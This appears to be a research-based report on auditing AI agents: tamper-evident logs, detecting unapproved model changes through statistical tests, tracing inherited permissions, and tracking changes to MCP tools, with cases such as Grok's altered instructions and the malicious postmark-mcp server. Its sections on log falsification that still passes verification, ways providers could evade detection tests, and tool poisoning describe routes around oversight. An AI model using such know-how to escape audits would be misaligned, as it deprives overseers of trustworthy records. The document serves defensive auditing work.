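3. It computes a hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the contents, and stores it with the record.
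4. To verify the chain, a program repeats the calculation from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

The hash of record n is h(n) = H(h(n−1), n, c(n)), where c(n) is the record's content and H is the hash function. If somebody changes a price in record 500, the stored hash of that record no longer fits its contents. If they also recompute the hash, it no longer matches the copy in record 501. Each hash depends on all the records before it, so the latest one represents the whole log.

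The chain cannot reveal that its last records were deleted, because the shorter chain is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, therefore provides for keeping a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere, and a second party is best placed to hold them. If the same administrators control both the log and the program that verifies it, the chain can reveal accidents and tampering by people with fewer rights, but not a rewrite by the administrators.

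Even a perfect hash chain cannot prove that every event was recorded or that the records are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, since the system protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that all events do. Dai and colleagues tested whether a chain would reveal false records by adding one to a harness and making the harness falsify its log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

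Zhao proves the point about completeness in general terms. Suppose the agent's log contains the same two approved emails on two different days. On the first day, the agent sent only those two. On the second, it also sent a third without approval, which never reached the log. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion about both days, so if they conclude that every email had approval, they will be wrong about the second. Signatures and hash chains do not help, since both logs are intact. The mail server's own record would show the third email.

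### Who keeps the records

The audited system should not be able to change or delete its own records, since they would then be only the system's own account of its work. Even if nobody intends to deceive, a software fault can affect both an agent's actions and its log, and a team under pressure may tidy up a log before an audit.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log designed to be append-only, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log. A language model first reviewed the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. People checked a sample of the wider review, but that sample did not include this property.

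Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners a mix of altered and unaltered records. The most accurate examiner recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

The agent's account should be able to add records but not edit or remove them, and someone outside the team that runs the agent should administer the store. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that the security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already call for separation of duties and protection of audit information. Zhao recommends assigning a second system, such as a gateway or the authorisation server, to record important actions as well, and regularly comparing its records with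 the agent's.

A second team in the same company may be independent enough for an internal audit. An outside auditor would still have to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that a log run by the operator "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". The provider's bill is useful partly because it comes from outside the company.

### Storage, privacy and divided records

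Full traces take up a lot of space, partly because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each step of a 20-step task adds one message of about the same size, a system that stores the full input every time keeps 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages' worth of text, more than ten times the 20 in the conversation itself. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this duplication.

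Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and that companies should keep more detail for high-risk agents than for low-risk ones such as meeting summarisers. They also point out that network security teams have long handled large volumes by sampling, for example by logging one packet in a thousand.

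Sampling works well for measuring averages but badly for finding rare events. If a company keeps 1% of its traces, the trace of a single forbidden payment has a 99% chance of being discarded. Sampling also makes a missing trace weaker evidence, since most missing traces were dropped by design. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every call, with its identifiers, versions, permission and outcome, and to sample only the long texts. For tools that can send money or data out of the company, the short record should also include the arguments.

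The long texts also contain most of the personal data. Supplier emails contain names and phone numbers, and an agent that handles job applications would record applicants' life histories in its traces. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. An auditor can then check versions and permissions without reading anyone's correspondence, and ask for the content only when a case requires it. Zhao adds that the second record should contain only the fields needed for the decision.

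A system can delete personal data from a log that nobody may otherwise alter. *aiAuthZ* computes the log's chain from hashes of the content, not from the content itself, so the chain can still pass verification after a deletion. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the record, and adds an entry about the erasure. Unless the system mixes a secret value into each hash, someone could still identify short items such as phone numbers by hashing all likely numbers and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

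Retention also has to suit the audit schedule. If a company keeps traces for 90 days and its auditors come once a year, they can examine at most the last 90 days in detail. The law may require longer retention. The short records are cheap enough to keep for longer than the texts, along with the old baselines that auditors will need to interpret them. A provider's records can also expire, as Facchini found with OpenAI's usage history.

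Other companies hold much of the evidence about an agent. The model provider knows which model it served, a cloud host may know which computers ran it, and the owner of an outside tool knows what the tool did with a request. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that these companies generally do not share such records, and they call for a common trace format that includes rules on access and retention. Until one exists, the deployer has to secure access by contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it. The best time to ask is before signing, when the buyer can still choose another supplier.

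## How can an unapproved model change be detected?

If the deployer holds the model's files, an automated check can compare them with the approved baseline and detect any edit with near certainty. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the deployer sees only the provider's labels and the model's responses, so it usually has to infer a change from statistical tests. These tests now cost as little as a few cents a year, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a given model.

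### When the deployer holds the files

A company that runs its own model has the weights on disk, along with the instructions, the serving settings and the rules of any filter. It also has the tokenizer, the file that divides text into tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. A change to any of these can alter the responses, so the baseline should include a hash of each. The check then works as follows:

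1. At approval, a program computes a hash of every file and stores the list in the baseline.
2. The person who approves the release signs the list.
3. Whenever the serving software loads the model, and perhaps once an hour after that, a program computes the hashes again.
4. The program first verifies the signature, then compares the two lists and reports any file that differs, is missing or is new.

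The list of hashes needs a signature because someone who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a hash stored alongside them. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this list. If the approver keeps the secret key away from the servers, an administrator can still change the files but cannot produce a valid signature for the new list.

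A hash shows that a file has changed but not by how much, so an extra space in a settings file raises the same alert as a new set of weights. Hashing the instructions also causes false alarms if the software inserts the date or the user's name into them before each request. In that case, the company can hash the fixed template and record the inserted text separately.

An operator who controls the server could report the hash of the approved file on disk while running other weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss a remedy called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code and weights it has loaded. They ran a small model from Meta's openly released Llama family on a single graphics processor with and without this protection. The protection reduced output per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous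 requests and by about 15% with one request at a time.

A provider could offer the same proof to its customers, which would make most of the statistical tests described below unnecessary. But the customer would have to trust the maker of the hardware, and someone would have to publish the hash of the correct weights. Cai and colleagues see adoption by providers as the main obstacle.

Comparing hashes shows what is running, but an auditor also needs to know who approved it. Each deployment record should therefore match an approval of the same hash, for the same system, dated before the deployment. If a company's servers record 14 deployments in September and only 13 have such an approval, the other may be an emergency repair that the policy lets staff approve afterwards, or it may be an unapproved change. As with traces, the auditor should match in both directions, also checking that each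 approved change was deployed. If a company approved a new filter for 12 servers and only 11 deployed it, the remaining server is still running the old filter.

### Grok's changed instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users of the social network X who tag its account. In 2025, its behaviour on X changed abruptly three times. xAI blamed two of the changes on employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

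In February, Grok briefly censored certain sources, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Early on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that Grok began that day to answer dozens of posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were unrelated. The change came to light because these replies were public.

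xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, explained that the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Whoever made the change had circumvented the review process. The company did not disclose how the person had done it or who it was, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. It promised three measures: to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team that would watch around the clock for problems its automated systems had missed.

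Comparing hashes is a good way to detect this kind of change. A program that compared the instructions in use with the last reviewed version every few minutes would have raised an alert in May without having to judge what Grok wrote about South Africa. It would have needed to read the instructions from the production servers, because a change that bypasses review may leave no trace in the review system. It would also have needed a baseline that the employee who made the change could not edit. Publishing the instructions on GitHub is a weaker safeguard because outsiders cannot verify that Grok uses the published text.

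The third incident was harder to attribute. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative, 2025) reported that an update to other code Grok depends on took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code in the update, which it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

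Musk also blamed the underlying model. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the model itself. The instructions, the surrounding code and the weights may each have contributed, and only xAI has the records to determine which did. A check limited to the instruction file could not have detected the code change, so the baseline should also cover the code that assembles the model's input. Even this broader check would not have prevented the harm if xAI had approved the July update, because it detects only unapproved changes.

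### What a provider's labels prove

A deployer that uses a provider's model usually can't hash the model's files to check for changes, because it doesn't have them. It sends requests to an endpoint, the address at which the provider offers a particular model, and gets back text and a few labels. The labels are easy to record, and a change in one is good evidence that something has changed, though the absence of a change is much weaker evidence that everything is the same.

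A version name identifies only the model the deployer requested. Some names are designed to point to the newest version, and even a specific name can lead to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Together AI disclosed this in its public changelog, but a deployer that did not read it would have kept receiving answers under the old name.

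The served-model field in a response is meant to identify the model that answered. It can reveal a declared redirect, but the provider or an intermediary fills it in, and their software may copy the requested name. Some providers also return a fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced the response. The provider decides which settings the code covers, so changing other settings doesn't alter it.

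A provider can also serve a model badly without knowing it. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could not have learned of these faults from the model's label, because Anthropic had not yet found them. Facchini compared GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 2026, and the results also suggest that a model's behaviour can change under the same dated name.

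Asking a model to identify itself does little to detect an unapproved change. Cai and colleagues asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. When the researchers added an instruction telling other models that they were Llama, those models identified themselves correctly much less often.

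### Log-probability tracking

A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, then chooses one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. A small change in the model's weights will usually shift these log probabilities, even if the chosen token stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues based a test for model changes on this.

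The test cannot simply check whether the numbers are identical, because they fluctuate even when the model has not changed. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different hardware. The test therefore compares averages:

1. Send the same very short prompt, such as the letter "x", N times and ask for one token of output. Store the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
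2. Later, do the same again.
3. List every token that appears in either sample. If a response does not include one of them, use the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.

With n tokens, and with a₁(i) and a₂(i) as the two averages for token i, the statistic is

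S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Suppose only two tokens appear. At approval their averages were −0.50 and −1.20, and a month later they are −0.62 and −1.10. The differences are 0.12 and 0.10, so S = (0.12 + 0.10)/2 = 0.11. As probabilities, the first token fell from about 61% to 54% and the second rose from about 30% to 33%.

To find out whether 0.11 is more than the usual fluctuation, the auditor shuffles the samples. If the model is unchanged, it makes no difference which responses came first. A program repeatedly pools all 2N responses, divides them at random into two groups of N, and computes S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original value. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.11, the p-value is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a change. If 300 reach it, 0.11 is ordinary noise for this model.

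The number of responses limits how small the p-value can be. With three responses on each side, the six can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Two of those (the actual division and its mirror image) give the original value, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

#### Results on altered models

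Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in total, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They did this by training the model further, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The researchers compared their method with a set of 100 algebra questions and with model equality testing, which compares longer passages of text.

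| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen altered model than to an unaltered one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate overall, but it is much cheaper. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the paper's token counts, one response per prompt each hour. At that rate, collecting the ten responses for one side of a comparison takes ten hours.

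The methods differed more in their sensitivity to small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected a change when about 0.1% of a model's weights were deleted, whereas the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were deleted, and model equality testing only when about half were. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary further training.

Light fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights, was hard for every method to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. This limitation matters for auditors because companies often use LoRA to adapt a model to a new task.

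#### Four months of hourly tracking

The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Testing that often at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm per endpoint per day, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this rule, they would not have reported the shift of 0.11 in the example above.

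The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they tracked for a combined 6.9 years. No provider confirmed a change. The researchers contacted four: xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The rate of 0.86 therefore counts large, sudden shifts in the numbers rather than confirmed model replacements.

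Comparing each day with the next can still miss a large change made in small steps, because each step may stay below the threshold. An auditor should therefore also keep the responses collected on the day of approval and compare new ones with them. If Facchini had stored GPT-4.1's log probabilities in September 2025, a year later a few requests could have provided a far more sensitive test for a change than thousands of investment decisions.

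Many deployers cannot use the method because it needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned them. Access can also be lost. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. The requirement did not apply to OpenAI's own interface. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" as a test and answer it with the original model. The method might also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times, because it checks only the first.

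### Tests that need only text

If a provider returns no log probabilities, an auditor can compare the output text instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for whether text from the endpoint and text from a reference could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then adds the average counts within the two samples and subtracts twice the average count between them. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same model, and positive if responses resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. For example, averages of 6.0 and 6.2 within the samples and 5.5 between them give 6.0 + 6.2 − 11.0 = 1.2. Shuffling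 can again show how often chance would produce such a value.

With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against the distortions Gao and colleagues tried, so it detected a typical one about three times in four. The distortions included storing the weights at lower precision and adding watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and some were further from the published model than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

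The test assumes that both samples use the same decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If the provider changes the default temperature, the test may report a difference even though the weights are the same. A provider can also weaken the test by using a different model for only some of the responses. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of responses came from a lower-precision copy of the model, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

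#### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of text needed by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the weights raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%. Lower temperatures magnify differences between scores, so at a temperature of 0.01 the same change raises it to 73%. If one token had started a full point ahead, the model would have picked it practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the change, and the test would not have detected the change.

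Finding border inputs requires no access to the model's internals. The auditor sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then sends each of these prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. In later checks, the auditor sends five of them three times each and measures how far the mix has moved. Several prompts are necessary because three responses to a single prompt can easily mislead. If two answers are equally likely, all three responses will be the same a quarter of the time.

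On altered versions of nine open models, the method had an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. An adapted version of model equality testing had an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had border inputs, far more than the share that returns log probabilities. A separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints found lasting changes at eight. One was Together AI's redirect of the Mistral model, which gave the method a confirmed detection that the earlier tracking study lacked.

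#### API-TAIL and partial substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses cases where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It is also designed to avoid accusing honest providers, which may use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words or default instructions without documenting them.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. For each response from the endpoint, the copy computes how improbable each token was and compares this with what the model would expect of its own text. The total excess, divided by its standard deviation, is the response's score. The audit then proceeds in three steps:

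1. It finds the temperature at which the scores of the entire batch come closest to adding up to zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which shift all responses together.
2. It counts the responses whose score is still above 3. A substitute model tends to produce individual responses that remain improbable at any temperature.
3. It compares the count with a threshold. To set this, the auditor runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds, for each, the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

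In the tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 responses out of 200. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 responses come from the other model, so the audit succeeds if enough of those 20 look improbable.

Mei and colleagues tested an audit on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with published weights. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To simulate substitution, they mixed responses from cheaper models with responses from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the audit detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, which all involved the previous release of the same model, the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

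These results need some caution. The researchers classed the endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, without inspecting the weights. They also constructed the dishonest mixtures themselves, so the study did not catch a real provider cheating. The list of legitimate configurations also affects the result. When the list left out repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate at the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. An endpoint that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

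#### Cruder comparisons

Benchmarks (standard sets of questions) can expose a much weaker model but not a subtle change. Cai and colleagues found that a lower-precision copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. Programs they trained to tell the two models' outputs apart did no better than guessing. Even with randomness switched off, commercial endpoints never exactly reproduced the responses of the researchers' local copies across 100 questions, so requiring an exact match is too strict a test.

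In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared the distributions of features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary in generated reviews and news stories. This method could distinguish between models, but most of those they tested were already obsolete.

Other methods try to identify which known model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used one such method, LLMmap, along with model equality testing, to examine unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, both methods indicated that the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models. LLMmap is designed to ignore small changes, so it can help expose a false model but is unsuitable for detecting an update to the right one.

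#### Choosing a test

The results in the table come from different models and different kinds of change, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it requires | Result in tests | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities; earlier responses to the same prompt | AUC of 0.915 | Light fine-tuning; changes after the first token |
| Model equality testing | Reference responses with the same decoding settings | Median power of 77.4% | Mixed models; very small changes |
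| Border inputs | Control of the temperature; prompts with tied answers | AUC of 0.9 | Endpoints without usable border inputs |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights; a list of legitimate settings | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings | Previous release of the same model; closed models |

The purchasing agent described earlier uses a provider's closed model, so the company cannot run API-TAIL. It could track log probabilities if the provider returns them and otherwise look for border inputs. Either way, it should collect the reference responses on the day of approval, because responses collected after a change would make the changed model look normal. It should also send the test requests from the agent's own account and region, since the provider may serve other customers from different hardware or with a different model version.

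### Why a difference shows neither cause nor harm

All of these tests compare outputs, and many causes can produce the same difference. The provider may have replaced the weights, lowered their precision, added instructions or installed new hardware. The deployer may also have caused the difference, for example by updating the software that sends the requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues do not try to separate these causes, and argue that a provider should disclose any systematic change because it can affect users' results. Whether a particular change needed approval depends on the audit criteria. For example, an approval may allow new hardware but forbid new weights.

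The size of a difference is also a poor measure of harm. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the names of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Gao and colleagues found that their statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in accuracy on programming tasks. Some pairs of endpoints produced very different text but were about equally bad at programming.

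A small difference can matter more than a large one. For example, a light fine-tune that makes the purchasing agent favour one supplier might hardly affect its response to the letter "x". A test that finds no difference therefore does not prove that the model is the approved one. *Real Money, Fake Models* gives this warning about model equality testing, which covers only the sampled responses.

To find the cause, an auditor can check the provider's changelog, ask the provider for its deployment records and review the deployer's own recent changes. To assess the harm, the company has to repeat the tests on which the approval was based. For the purchasing agent, it repeats the same price comparisons and checks that the agent still declines the test payment. If the agent passes, the company has evidence that the change did no harm in those tasks, but still does not know whether version A is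 answering.

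## How can new tools and wider permissions be detected?

An automated check can detect a new tool or a wider permission by comparing three lists: what someone approved for the agent, what the company's systems let it do, and what it has done. Completing these lists is harder than comparing them, because an agent can inherit permissions from groups and roles, and a tool can change while its name stays the same.

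### Approved, granted and used permissions

Approved permissions are those in the baseline. Granted permissions are those the company's systems currently let the agent use, whether or not anyone intended it. Used permissions are those the agent exercised during the review period, according to the records of the mail server, the payment system and the other systems it acts on.

| Approved | Granted | Used | Meaning |
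|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal work |
| Yes | Yes | No | Access to consider removing |
| Yes | No | No | Nobody has set up the access, or someone has withdrawn it |
| No | Yes | No | An expansion that the agent has not used |
| No | Yes | Yes | A breach, or an approval that nobody recorded |
| Yes | No | Yes | An incomplete list of grants |
| No | No | Yes | An incomplete list of grants, and also a breach or an unrecorded approval |

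If A is the set of approved permissions, G the set granted and U the set used, the expansions are G \ A, the permissions granted without approval. U \ A contains permissions used without approval, and (A ∩ G) \ U contains approved grants that were not used and could be considered for removal. U \ G contains permissions that were used but are missing from the list of grants. An agent cannot normally use a permission it doesn't have, so if U \ G contains anything, the list probably omits an inherited role, or the grant ended after the use but before the list was made.

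All three lists must describe permissions in the same way. If they record only "send mail", they will still match after an administrator removes the limit to company addresses. Each entry should therefore state the action, the system or data it affects, and any limit. The check should treat a loosened or removed limit as a new permission.

Whether a permission counts as "never used" depends on how long the auditor looks. If an agent needs a permission about once every 180 days, at random times, the chance that it doesn't use it in a given 90 days is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The auditor should therefore ask what the permission is for before recommending its removal.

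### A payment tool that nobody gave to the agent

The purchasing agent described earlier logs in with a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. The account has two direct grants, which let it write recommendations and send mail to company addresses. It also belongs to the group "Purchasing". The group has the role "Buyer", which lets its members read the supplier register and the price list.

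In mid-September, an administrator gives the purchasing group a second role, "Invoice clerk", so that its staff can settle small invoices themselves. The role allows payments of up to €2,000. The company's payment server offers its payment tool to every account with permission to pay, so the agent's list of tools grows from four to five. The administrator has not changed the agent's account and may not remember that it belongs to the group.

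A report of direct grants lists the same two entries before and after the change. The report was incomplete from the start. Comparing the three sets could have revealed this on the first day, because the agent was reading prices and the report listed no permission to do so.

To find the payment permission, a program follows the links between accounts, groups, roles and systems:

1. It starts at the agent's service account and lists the direct grants.
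2. It follows each link to a group, a role, another account that the agent can log in as, or another agent that it can instruct.
3. It adds the permissions it finds there and records the route.
4. It repeats the search from each new place, skipping those it has already visited, until it finds nothing new.
5. It compares the result with the approved baseline.

If D(x) is the set of permissions attached directly to x, the agent's granted permissions are the union of D(x) over every x that the program can reach from the agent's account. Before the change, this union contains the four approved permissions. Afterwards it also contains permission to make payments of up to €2,000, so G \ A has one member. The alert should include the route (service account, Purchasing, Invoice clerk) because it shows how to fix the problem. Removing the Invoice clerk role from the Purchasing group would also stop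 the staff from paying invoices, so it is better to move the agent to its own group.

The program should run after a change to any group or role, since this can widen an agent's permissions without changing its own account. The company can also start from a dangerous permission, such as sending payments, and list every account that can reach it. This quickly covers many agents at once.

Links through other agents are easy to overlook. If a separate payments agent acts on requests that arrive by internal mail, the purchasing agent can cause a payment without payment permission. The bank's records would name only the payments agent. Records are also confused by token passthrough, a fault in which a tool's server uses its caller's login credential to contact another system. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) explains that the other system then attributes the server's actions to the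 credential's owner.

The search overstates the agent's access if it ignores a system's conditions, such as a rule that payments need a second person's approval. It can also miss access that the records don't show, such as access through a password in a file that the agent can read. To check a doubtful result, the auditor can query the access system about whether the agent's account may make a particular payment, or try the action on a test copy.

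### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. The main MCP software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

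The client sends the server a tools/list request. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which contains its name, description, input format and sometimes output format. The client passes the descriptions to the model, which chooses a tool, and the client then sends the call to the server. Because the model reads the descriptions, a change in their wording can change the agent's behaviour. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in a description, which security researchers call tool poisoning.

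Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), its page on change notices, answer most of an auditor's questions:

| Question | Specification of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a client obtain the current list? | Yes. A server that offers tools must answer the request. |
| Does every caller get the same list? | Not necessarily. The list may depend on the caller's permissions, but not on the connection. |
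| Does a change trigger a notice? | It should, but only if the server supports notices and the client has subscribed. |
| Does a server's name identify it? | No. Two servers may use the same name. |
| Does a "read-only" label prove that a tool changes nothing? | No. Clients must distrust such labels unless they trust the server. |

An auditor who requests the purchasing agent's tool list from an account outside the Purchasing group gets four tools, while the agent gets five, so the check has to use the agent's own credentials. It should also compare the result with the tool definitions recorded in the traces, because a malicious server could break the rule and return a different list to the auditor.

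The notices make detection faster but are not enough on their own. A notice signals only that the list has changed, so the client still has to request the list again. If the connection breaks, the client must subscribe again, and the protocol no longer redelivers lost messages over web connections, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). The specification also does not require a notice when someone changes the code behind a tool but not its definition.

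The July version also helps auditors by requiring requests sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the message itself. A gateway can therefore count calls to each tool without reading their contents, and this count is evidence for the list of used permissions. Tool lists now come with a suggested storage time, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A client may use a stored list for that long, so the check should request a fresh one.

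### How a tool changes under the same name

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists several ways in which a trusted server can turn malicious: new tool descriptions, a move to another address, altered code and a compromised dependency (outside software that the server relies on). Honest developers make the same kinds of change when they release updates. According to the catalogue, current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. One reason, according to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, is that after a user approves a tool, clients typically do not fetch and verify its full definition again before each use.

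The baseline should therefore contain several records of each tool, since each can miss changes that another reveals.

| Record | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description and input format | New wording, or a new input such as "copy to" | New code behind the same definition |
| Server version and address | A new release, or a move to another host | A change without a new version number |
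| Code and dependencies | Any edit to the installed software | Code that runs on someone else's server |
| Reply to a fixed test call | Different behaviour on that call | Different behaviour on other calls |

Hashes work here as they do for model files, but the program first has to put each definition into a standard form. Otherwise it will raise an alert when a server lists the same tools in a different order. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), for example, one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing server descriptions and another did not, which produced 34 false reports of a change among 781 comparisons.

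If a tool runs on an outside company's server, the deployer cannot hash its code and has to rely on test calls. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools came to give different replies, although every recorded server version stayed the same. That count excludes three other tools, two affected by the study's own test software and one by a change on the measuring computer. An unchanged version number is therefore weak evidence that a tool behaves as before. Different replies are also only weak evidence that the code has changed, since a search tool will return new results when its data changes.

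### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name on npm, a site that distributes software packages. Postmark confirmed that it had no connection with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

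According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as expected. In version 1.0.16, Koi found only one change, an added line that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the developer.

The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Snyk's advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), appeared on 26 September, so at least nine days passed between the change and the advisory. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies could go on forwarding mail until someone removed them, so the total duration of the forwarding is unknown.

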